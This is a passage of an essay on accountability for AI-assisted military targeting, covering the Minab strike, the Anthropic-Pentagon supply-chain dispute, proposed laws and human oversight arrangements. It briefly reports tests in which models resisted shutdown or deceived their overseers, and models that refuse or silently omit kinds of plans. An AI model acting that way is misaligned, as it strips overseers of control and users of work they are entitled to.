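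The duty would be easiest to defend for software that can only stop attacks. The Cove describes an Australian proposal from 2018 for "minimally-just autonomy", in which weapons learn to recognise and avoid protected objects and signals of surrender. A false alarm delays or prevents a strike, so the system doesn't have to be nearly as accurate as one that picks targets. It could still do harm if officers took the absence of an alarm as clearance to attack.

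### Harm that nobody could have foreseen

Some philosophers think that learning machines will cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias named this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them can know and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning while in use can follow rules that nobody wrote or can inspect. Matthias concluded that a society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do.

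Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. Its programmers could say they had disclosed the risk and could not control what it later learned. The commanding officer could say the order did not determine the weapon's choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Since a just war requires somebody to answer for each killing, Sparrow concluded that deploying such weapons is unethical.

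A person who approves a strike on the advice of AI software may know too little to deserve the blame, even though their approval seems to settle who is responsible. An article in Small Wars Journal discusses who is responsible when an AI system mistakes a hospital for a command centre. The commander had to decide quickly on a recommendation made with near-certain confidence, the analyst could not see the millions of data points behind it, and the programmer had written the algorithm long before.

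The usual reply is that the people who field a system are responsible for its mistakes. They may not know which mistakes it will make, but they know it will make some and, if they have tested it, roughly how often. A commander who approves 1,000 targets from a system that is right 97% of the time can honestly believe that each target, considered individually, is military, but not that all 1,000 are. The commander should expect about 30 wrong strikes, and someone either decided that this was acceptable or never asked whether it was.

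This reply is good enough for most kinds of responsibility. It is fair to make the people who chose the system explain themselves, to remove them from their posts, or to have their government compensate the victims. Choosing it does not make them war criminals, since they didn't intend any particular wrong strike. Sparrow's worry remains for a weapon whose behaviour nobody could have predicted even in outline, but Minab and Belgrade involved only old records that somebody could have checked.

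The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described nearly the opposite danger, in which blame falls on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they could barely control, which protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A panel light indicated that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, and many accounts still blame the operators.

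An officer with twenty seconds per target is in much the same position. Small Wars Journal proposes three tests of real control, which would also work as tests of fair blame:

- whether the operator could explain why the system chose the target, and what it tends to get wrong
- whether there was time for a genuine legal assessment
- whether the operator could refuse despite a high confidence score

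Requiring an explanation may be too strict, because a system's good record on similar targets can justify relying on it even when its reasoning is obscure. An officer who fails the other two tests had little control, and the blame should go to whoever set the pace.

It is unclear how often armed forces scapegoat the person most directly involved in a mistake. The Pentagon cleared the captain and crew of the Vincennes, and nobody was punished for the mistaken Kabul strike of 2021. Military investigations have held nobody responsible at any level at least as often as they have scapegoated that person.

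### Designers, buyers and testers

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, proposes in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that everyone in the chain should bear responsibility, but to different degrees. Armed forces already distinguish between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. A soldier who misreads ambiguous signals and fires on a van full of civilians faces different consequences from one who does so recklessly. Santoro would judge an engineer who followed established procedures in good faith more leniently than one who ignored known failures. For a procurement officer, he would ask whether the evaluation was rigorous.

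This is sensible as a moral scheme, and it answers both Sparrow and Elish by spreading responsibility over the people who had some control. But Santoro also writes that military justice and the law of armed conflict already have the legal frameworks for these distinctions, which only need to be deliberately extended to the new roles. He cites no law that would extend them, and the extension would have to be large.

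The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the American military's criminal code, covers service members, so a uniformed procurement officer who skipped a required check could face a charge of dereliction of duty under Article 92. The code covers contractors only when they accompany forces in the field during a declared war or a contingency operation, so it would not cover an engineer who writes targeting software in an office in the United States. Another statute lets federal courts try contractors and civilian employees for serious crimes committed abroad, but it would not cover that engineer either. The law on war crimes can apply to anyone, but an engineer who knew nothing of a particular attack would rarely have the knowledge or intent required for a conviction.

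Civil suits against suppliers face other obstacles. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued both the United States and companies that had worked on the Aegis system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because they arose from combat. American courts also protect military suppliers that build to government-approved specifications, as long as they warned of any dangers they knew about. That condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose faults.

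The law can reach designers and buyers more easily through the state. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review the legality of every new weapon, means or method of warfare, but it is unsettled whether advisory software counts. The Cove suggests that Australia should review such software again whenever somebody updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model. This would give specific people a duty, and others could later show if they had neglected it.

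Graded responsibility can also be spread across so many people that nobody feels responsible. If forty people each contributed a fortieth of a bad strike, no share may justify more than a mild rebuke. A partial remedy is to have one named officer sign for each system's error rate on each kind of target before anyone uses the system. That officer would not be guilty of every mistake, but would have to explain why the error rate was acceptable.

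### The law applied to Minab

The published legal analysis and the UN findings on the Minab strike both concern a wrong record that neither people nor software corrected. Just Security published its analysis when only the preliminary inquiry was known. It finds that the strike on its face violated the principle of distinction, because the building was a school. It also finds the strike difficult to reconcile with the duty to verify, because the target could not move, the data were years old, and unclassified satellite images showed the change. A military lawyer working from the same record would not have noticed the error, which Just Security takes as a sign of systemic failure.

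The duty of constant care raises a separate question about the later missiles. According to Just Security, three missiles hit the compound. After the first, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. If someone learned what the first missile had hit in time to stop the others, failing to stop them would be much more serious than the original error. If all three followed a fixed programme with no reassessment, the planners would have to justify that choice.

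Just Security considers a war crimes prosecution unlikely because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to know that the building was a school. It describes command responsibility as possible in theory but unlikely without evidence that commanders had a specific warning. It reads the law as requiring that a commander knew of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, which seems to be the wrong test. Under the Rome Statute, "consciously disregarded" is the standard for civilian superiors, while a military commander can be liable for what he or she "should have known". The conclusion still holds if no subordinate committed a crime.

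Later reports weaken the commanders' position. CNN's sources said that senior officials had ignored repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Continuing after several such alerts looks more like recklessness than an inadvertent mistake, although an alert that a record is old does not warn that the building is a school. Recklessness could matter a great deal under the Galić standard, but probably much less under the Rome Statute.

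In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further, finding "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) and other news reports. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building, and rejected the idea that they had hit it while attacking the base next door. This is compatible with the American account, in which officers took the building's coordinates from a record that listed it as military, because they could have aimed at the building deliberately without knowing it was a school.

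The finding is less decisive than the headlines suggested, because "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The crime it names also fits the facts awkwardly. An indiscriminate attack is usually one that the attackers don't or can't aim at a specific military target, but these missiles hit the places they were aimed at. A court might accept that firing at an unverified target is also indiscriminate, but that would stretch the usual meaning of the term.

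| Kind of responsibility | What an accuser must show | How strong the public case on Minab is |
|---|---|---|
| The state's | American forces broke a rule, such as the duty to verify | Strong |
| Dereliction of duty | A service member knew of a duty, or should have, and neglected it | Plausible, but nobody has publicly named the person |
| War crime | Intent and knowledge, or recklessness by some courts' standard | Disputed, and dependent on what the alerts said |
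| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime that the commander should have known of | Weak unless someone first proves the crime |

Just Security prefers the charge of dereliction because it does not require intent to hit a school. But that charge would be easiest to bring against the officer who turned the old record into coordinates. The code does not cover the civilian intelligence staff who failed to update the database, or the defence secretary, whose cuts left few people to check for civilian harm. According to Erfan, no civilian harm official reviewed the site before the strike. A prosecution could therefore be legally sound and still make the officer a crumple zone in Elish's sense.

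The state's responsibility is the easiest to establish but the hardest to enforce, since the United States largely investigates itself. American rules require an investigation of any credible allegation, and Just Security argues that this duty applies whether or not the president admits that the strike was American. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the UN mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

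### Records of a decision

The public disagreement about Minab is largely about facts that a computer could have recorded, such as whether Maven displayed an alert and who dismissed it. Because the law judges people by what they knew at the time, investigators need to see what was on the screen when somebody approved the strike, even if the database has changed since. To reconstruct a decision that followed AI advice, they would need at least:

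- the exact version of the model, with its settings and prompt
- the database entries and images it used, with their dates
- its full output, including the confidence score and the options it ranked lower
- every alert it displayed, who dismissed it, and the reason given
- the times at which each person opened and approved the file
- the legal advice, and any evidence the reviewer held independently of the system
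- the test results for that kind of target, and the name of whoever accepted the error rate

Running the model again later cannot replace records made at the time, because language models can answer the same question differently each time and the supplier may have withdrawn that version. Most of these records could be saved automatically, but an officer has to write down the reasons for dismissing an alert, and one with 86 seconds per target will write very little. The Cove proposes a tag for recommendations that rest on doubtful data or a recently updated model. The tag would change what the unit has to document and trigger a review afterwards, without stopping the strike, so that the paperwork is concentrated where a mistake is most likely.

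Good records would also protect junior officers. If a log showed that a reviewer had 20 seconds and no recent image, an inquiry would have reason to look at the people who arranged the work that way. But some officers may record fewer doubts, since a written doubt looks bad after a failed strike. A rule that treats a missing entry as a fault in itself would reduce that temptation.

Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that accountability begins with the training data, the testing, and the incentives that reward speed, so records should cover a system's whole life and support independent review. Marijan cites Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in 2024. He was the first publicly known victim of an airstrike in which officials had acknowledged using AI to help find targets, and it took a joint investigation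 by The Independent and Airwars to identify him. If the headquarters that ordered a strike holds the only log, it can decide whether anyone else reads it. Automatically sending a copy to an inspector outside the chain of command would take little effort and make the log much harder to lose.

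## Suppliers, legislatures and courts as outside checks

An inspector who received such a log might still struggle to judge it. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, explains that secrecy hides most military operations from the public, and that the workings of a large AI model are obscure even to the people who run it. Outsiders face both obstacles when armed forces use such models in secret.

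Secrecy and opacity each have a usual remedy, but neither remedy works when a system is both secret and opaque. Inspectors, lawyers and committee staff with security clearances check secret operations on the public's behalf, but they need to understand what they see. Researchers test opaque civilian models by putting thousands of questions to them and publishing the failures, which they can't do with a classified system. Deeks therefore looks to others besides the traditional overseers, including the technology companies that supply the models. In 2026 one of those companies tried to limit what the American military could do with its model, and the dispute went to court.

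### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon some uses, such as offensive cyber operations, that it denied to ordinary customers, but its terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While both limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

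In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

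Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because a company that is a danger to sensitive systems is not one the Pentagon should need to compel as an essential supplier.

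Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The air war against Iran, in which Central Command used Claude, began the following day.

The formal designation reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, had emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Hegseth had invoked two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won an early ruling in California on 26 March, but in April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals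 judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active conflict.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in the California case. The government had first suggested that the company could tamper with Claude during an operation. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to punish the company for criticising them.

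In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, relying on a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could pose a risk without a kill switch, because it shapes each new version of Claude in training and the Pentagon can't use old versions for ever.

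| | California court, 27 August | Appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" who might sabotage a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product |
| Was the designation retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it followed from refusing a contract term |
| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes | No, because Anthropic got a hearing later |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation stands |

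The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two results are compatible. The courts disagree about motive. Hegseth's threat was tied to a contract term, which supports the appeals court. But he also tried to stop contractors from doing non-military business with Anthropic, a step that wasn't needed to protect military systems.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects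 the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction. The request was still pending on 20 November, and the designation remains in force.

### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is democratic accountability, since voters can remove a government but not a company's board. If ten suppliers each wrote their own prohibitions, an army would fight under ten sets of rules that no legislature had passed, and some suppliers might have much worse values than Anthropic. Vendor limits could also interfere with urgent operations. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time to get an exception, but a commander with ninety seconds to act can't wait for a company to respond. Reuters' *US appeals court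 upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes a narrower version of the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the forces that depend on it. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which even Lin accepted the Pentagon could do, but it does not obviously justify treating the supplier as a security threat.

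Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer may know its product is unfit for a use. It can say so without claiming a say in strategy, as an aircraft maker does when it states a maximum speed. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's limits came from knowing how "these particular models behave", including how they fail, and not from second-guessing how the Pentagon ran operations.

That argument fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a claim about reliability. But it mainly objected that the law has not caught up with the technology, and a flawless model would make that problem worse. Congress is responsible for deciding whether the law should change.

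It would be reasonable for suppliers to disclose their test results and for the government to decide whether to use a model, with the legislature able to read the results. If the results showed that a model too often failed to tell soldiers from civilians, a defence secretary who used it anyway would have to justify that decision. Any limit based on the results would lapse once a later model passed the tests. A permanent ban in a contract would apply equally to uses for which the model isn't ready and uses that are wrong in principle.

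Suppliers are a much weaker check once a system is in use. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk score that the government version of Claude records for each one, and it has no technical means of enforcing its terms. It can warn the Pentagon beforehand, but it can't tell whether officials heeded the warning.

Suppliers also took a risk by asking questions. Michael said he distrusted Anthropic partly because one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record concerned the January capture of Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Suppliers who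 believe this will probably report fewer problems, although Senators Banks and Gillibrand want to expand reporting requirements.

### Refusals, defaults and replaceable models

A supplier can influence a commander without being in the chain of command and without any bad intent. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) lists several ways this can happen: refusals built into the model, updates that change its behaviour, the threat of withdrawal, and gaps in what the user can reconstruct afterwards. Staff may also gradually adapt their expectations to what the product does well.

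Refusals are the easiest of these to notice. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Refusals like these, or like the content filter that cut off briefs in MA-Bench, can be serious in a war, but the staff know that something is missing. If a planner asks for ten courses of action, a model that avoids a certain type of plan can return ten plans of other types without anyone noticing the gap.

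Defaults are harder still to see. Suppose software recommends a strike only when striking has a lower expected cost than holding back. Let P be the chance that the target is valid, and let a wrong strike be w times as bad as missing a valid one. The software then recommends a strike when

P > w/(w + 1)

If w is 50, P has to exceed about 98%. If w is 10, about 91% is enough. A target that is 95% likely to be valid would therefore appear on the commander's list if w were 10 but not if it were 50. The commander would see a list of targets either way, and nothing would show that someone at a company or in a programme office had chosen w.

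Wei and Shu would not let the supplier make such choices. In their design, the state owns the software that routes each task to a model, applies the limits, requires human approval and keeps the log. Commercial models plug into this software and can be swapped, so if a supplier withdraws, the headquarters switches to another model or to a slower fallback. The headquarters could also give two models the same question and see immediately if only one of them proposed a certain type of plan.

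It is hard to say how well this would work, because the paper is conceptual and Wei and Shu keep the details of their own system as trade secrets. Each new model needs its own tests, so "replaceable" should mean that a second model has already passed its tests, not just that an engineer could install one.

Being able to switch suppliers easily also has a political drawback, because it makes it easier to ignore a supplier who is right. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Moving the limits into government software gives elected leaders the authority that the Pentagon says they should have, but it also lets officials loosen those limits without any outsider's agreement. A legislature would need to inspect that software as well as the models.

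### What legislatures have proposed

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments on human review largely support the witnesses. A law that requires more than approval is harder to write.

ARI, an American advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and defensive systems that have to react faster would be exempt. ARI argues that the rule would make human involvement the default and full autonomy the exception. The rule would be stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which sets no minimum time, and it could slow exchanges in which two sides' drones escalate before anyone intervenes.

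But five seconds per target is very little. At that rate, one officer could approve 5,000 targets in under seven hours, and even the reported 20 seconds for each of Lavender's targets was four times as long. ARI thinks that supervision tends to become rubber-stamping when people have little time, which is an argument against its own number. Its other proposal, which seems more useful, would require a supplier to document its tests, representative training data, known failure modes and suitable uses before the Pentagon awarded a contract. ARI wants to act early because constraints become much harder to add once a programme has users and political supporters.

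In June 2026 Representative Valerie Foushee offered an amendment to the 2027 defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Foushee, 2026) would require the defence secretary to review the risks of advanced AI, including systems that recommend targets "without meaningful human control or appropriate human judgment". The review would therefore cover software that only recommends, which the Pentagon's directive leaves out. The secretary would report to Congress within 180 days and publish an unclassified summary 30 days later.

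The amendment would also prohibit spending on several kinds of AI, such as systems that could release a nuclear weapon autonomously. It would also bar spending on systems that the secretary had found to pose an unacceptable risk to human control, after giving the developer notice and a chance to respond, a chance Anthropic did not get before its designation.

One of the prohibitions is probably too broad. It covers any advanced system that shows it can resist shutdown or materially deceive the people in charge of it, whether or not it succeeds. Researchers have already produced such behaviour in tests of several leading models, so a literal reading could bar the Pentagon from using much of the best software. The threshold for "advanced" is 10²³ computing operations in training, about a third of what GPT-3 used in 2020. But target recommendation, the use most closely connected to Minab, would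 get only a review.

Foushee submitted the text to the House Rules Committee, which in recent years has allowed votes on only a minority of the amendments it receives. It is unclear whether this one got a vote. The draft that a Senate panel approved is milder. It repeats the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment, so it would stop a future secretary from dropping the standard but would not make it stricter.

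Britain's Parliament has asked for similar information. *Proceed with Caution*, a December 2023 report by a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, urged the government to define autonomous weapons and to give Parliament enough information to scrutinise its policy. The committee accepted that some details were sensitive but warned ministers not to use secrecy to avoid accountability. The government declined to adopt a definition. Without one, a minister can truthfully deny that Britain has autonomous weapons, and members of Parliament have no agreed test for checking the claim.

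### Judging a system that outperforms the witnesses

Legislators usually learn whether a military system works by asking officers. This method fails when the software's judgement is better than the officers', because officers may be wrong when they disagree with the software, and their agreement adds little evidence that it works.

Legislators can still judge such a system by its results. Drug regulators approve medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show what happens to patients. For a targeting system, a committee would need to see at least:

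- how many recommendations the software made for each kind of target, how many of them people refused, and how long they took
- an error rate from a random sample, which investigators outside the command had checked against evidence the software did not use
- how the previous model, or a human staff, did on the same cases
- the cases in which people overruled the software, and who turned out to be right
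- the values built into it, such as w, and the name of whoever set them

The sample need not be huge. Suppose investigators fully check 300 randomly chosen recommendations and find six wrong targets. The best estimate of the error rate is 2%, and the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 4.3%. In a campaign of 13,000 strikes, that would mean roughly 100 to 560 wrong ones if nobody caught them. The estimate is imprecise, but Congress appears to know far less than this about Maven. The Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress and has staff with clearances, could draw the sample so that the Pentagon doesn't choose the cases.

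Secrecy is a poor reason for withholding every error figure. Publishing one overall error rate wouldn't reveal a target or a source. A breakdown by type of target might help an enemy find weak points, but a legislative committee could receive that in private.

The last item on the list needs no technical expertise, because a legislator has at least as much right as an engineer to decide how many missed launchers would justify one bombed school. Sampling is of little use for strategic decisions because they are too rare.

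### Soldiers who refuse

All these checks depend on somebody outside the armed forces finding out what they are doing. Soldiers can see this from the inside, and the law requires them to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. During the My Lai massacre of 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US troops and Vietnamese villagers, told his crew to shoot the Americans if they attacked, and got some of the villagers out. His report helped to stop the killing that day, but by then soldiers had killed hundreds of people, and most of the soldiers present had not refused their orders.

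One refusal may also change nothing. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into Beijing against the protesters. His superiors replaced him, the troops went in anyway, and he went to prison. But a government that needs thousands of people for an atrocity has to worry that many will refuse, or that one will tell a journalist.

Automation lowers the government's risk that someone will refuse to take part in an unlawful campaign or will report it, because fewer people are involved. In the Army corps that used Maven, for instance, the number fell from 2,000 to 20. If each person independently had a 1% chance of refusing or reporting, about 20 of the 2,000 would be expected to do so, and at least one almost certainly would. Among 20 people, the chance that anyone would is only 18%. In reality, people influence each other, and a commander could lower the chance further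 by picking the 20 for their loyalty.

Software could also prevent some crimes, since it doesn't kill out of fear or revenge. It would be most useful against crimes that soldiers commit on their own initiative, and most dangerous when the unlawful order comes from senior leaders. A soldier working from the outdated record probably wouldn't have refused the strike on Minab, and neither would a model using the same record.

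Developers could train models to refuse plainly unlawful orders while still letting people switch them off. Every copy would refuse, which would be a much stronger check than one pilot's conscience, but a decision to remove the refusal would also affect every copy. Under "all lawful uses" terms, the government that gives the order usually also decides what is lawful. A legislature that wanted to keep the older check, the need for people to carry out orders, could require a minimum number of people for certain uses of force, such as armed drones on the country's own territory. American missile launches already require more than one officer, although a machine could easily carry out all of the officers' steps.

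## Where in the process human judgement can be placed

A law requiring a minimum number of people for some uses of force would still have to specify what those people decide and when. Requiring a human "in the loop" leaves both questions open. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) quotes an Air Force officer's remark that the answer "depends upon where we draw the loop". Deveraux thinks the debate focuses on the last moments of a strike and neglects earlier choices.

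A person can approve each action, set limits in advance, watch the system while it runs, review selected cases a second time, or audit the results afterwards. A headquarters can combine these five arrangements, and each catches mistakes that the others miss.

### Approval and limits set in advance

Someone who approves each action decides whether a particular strike should go ahead now. This arrangement is best at catching mistakes specific to one strike, such as missing a bus that stopped beside the target after the software last assessed it. The person needs a current view of the target, evidence that has not passed through the software, and usually several minutes. Approval does nothing about targets the software never proposed, and it fails when all the evidence is wrong in the same way.

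*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case, without any AI, in which human approval failed to catch an error. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, twenty hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, but at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The approval still settled who was responsible, because Ramos told the commander at once whose decision it had been.

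People who are relied on to act also sometimes fail to. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate Stark, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired back because its crew had not activated its close-in gun and did not track the aircraft properly, according to Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026). In December 2024 the crew of another US Navy ship made the opposite mistake and shot down an American fighter they took for a Houthi missile (New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*).

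Planners can set limits hours or days in advance on what the system may attack, where, for how long, and at what risk to civilians. Deveraux suggests a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. The Pentagon could also ban autonomous weapons from attacking people, or wheeled military vehicles that are easy to confuse with civilian ones. More senior commanders would authorise the riskier weapons, but Deveraux warns against requiring approval from the highest level of command for every release, which would make a tactical tool too hard to use.

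A time limit works because it reduces how many civilians the weapon encounters:

expected wrong strikes = civilian vehicles entering per hour × hours on patrol × share misidentified

If one civilian vehicle enters the area every ten hours and the weapon misidentifies 2% of them (both invented figures), a ten-hour patrol will produce a wrong strike about once in 50 missions, and a two-hour patrol about once in 250. Planners setting such limits need to know how civilians move through the area and how often the system errs. Limits can rule out whole classes of mistake before anyone is under time pressure, but they don't prevent errors inside the permitted area. A planner who used the old American records to draw a boundary around the naval compound in Minab would have included the school.

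### Monitoring, second reviews and audits

In live monitoring, a person decides whether the system as a whole is working properly and halts it if not. The monitor needs a record of normal behaviour and enough time for a pattern to appear. For example, if software flags an average of ten vehicles a day, independently of each other, chance alone would produce twenty or more on only about one day in 290. A count of twenty is a good reason to investigate, although the enemy may have sent more vehicles. Monitoring catches sudden faults and new enemy tricks, but it misses isolated errors and any fault present from the start, because such a fault would look normal.

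People are poor at monitoring automated systems through long, uneventful periods. After the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, a general asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on the system for more than 35 years, calls it unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably.

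The power to halt a system can also fail. Hawley recounts that after the first of the two shootdowns, commanders left the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, to get a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then created a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but in automatic mode this let the system fire, and it destroyed the F-18. The Air Force then barred the Patriots from firing without its permission, which in effect removed them from the war, though fortunately no more ballistic missiles came.

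According to the Arms Control Association, the defence bill that a US Senate committee approved in June 2026 would require a way for people to intervene or shut a system down, and enough data for them to monitor it. The Patriot crews had a way to intervene, so training and the design of the controls matter at least as much as whether the controls exist.

In a second review, someone who did not help make the case for a strike decides whether the evidence supports another explanation. Only selected strikes are reviewed this way. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, American forces tracked a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours before a drone strike killed its driver, an aid worker named Zemerai Ahmadi, along with nine members of his family. The forces had been looking for a white Corolla, but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out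 that this is Afghanistan's most common kind of car. They also mistook containers of water for explosives.

The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, blamed the mistaken Kabul strike partly on confirmation bias. He recommended placing someone in the strike team whose job is to challenge its conclusions, according to Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021). The team also could not see evidence of a child at the site two minutes before launch (KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*). A challenger with only the team's own video would have missed the child too, so the challenger should have other sources and a direct line to whoever can stop the strike.

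Second reviews take minutes or hours, so a busy headquarters has to choose which targets to review. If it reviews 100 of 1,000 daily targets for an hour each, it needs about 13 reviewers working eight-hour days. These reviews can catch a false account that a whole team has come to believe, but they miss any errors among the other 900 targets. Choosing targets by a rule based on visible facts, such as whether people live nearby, is probably safer than choosing those with the software's lowest confidence scores, because the software may give a wrong answer a high score.

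An audit takes place after the strike, when investigators decide whether it was right and what has to change. They need complete logs, evidence from the site, and often weeks. An audit can find outdated records, repeated mistakes and badly chosen limits, but it can't help the people already killed. Deveraux proposes a database for reporting mishaps, like the one used in military aviation. The Senate bill would add near misses, which can reveal a fault before anyone dies.

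### Santoro's white van

Michael Santoro, who wants responsibility graded across everyone who builds and uses a system, would rely mainly on limits set in advance. In *Designing Lethal Decisions*, Santoro (2026) argues that last-minute human override is least reliable where the stakes are highest. In traffic management, people can see an error, reverse it, and accept the delay, but in combat they often can't, and a tired operator with no more information than the software is unlikely to correct its errors. Santoro would have operators watch for system-wide faults instead of questioning individual decisions.

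In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. A white van alone means little, so soldiers look at its route, its timing and whether it behaves unusually for the area. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, developers can in principle build them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress.

Any such model needs a threshold for action, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases another. Suppose 1,000 white vans approach a base in a month, and 20 of them carry bombs. Software scores each van's suspiciousness from 0 to 100. Striking a harmless van kills four people, and a bomb that gets through kills 10 or 20 people. These numbers are invented, and the deaths exclude the bombers.

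| Strike vans scoring above | Bombs missed, of 20 | Harmless vans struck, of 980 | Deaths if a missed bomb kills 10 | Deaths if it kills 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 98 | 402 | 412 |
| 70 | 4 | 20 | 120 | 160 |
| 90 | 10 | 2 | 108 | 208 |
| 99 | 17 | 0 | 170 | 340 |
| Never strike | 20 | 0 | 200 | 400 |

A threshold of 90 leads to the fewest deaths if each missed bomb kills 10 people, but 70 is better if each kills 20. A soldier at the gate can't work this out as a van approaches, and two soldiers would probably choose different thresholds. Santoro is therefore right that people should set the balance beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement, and be politically accountable for it.

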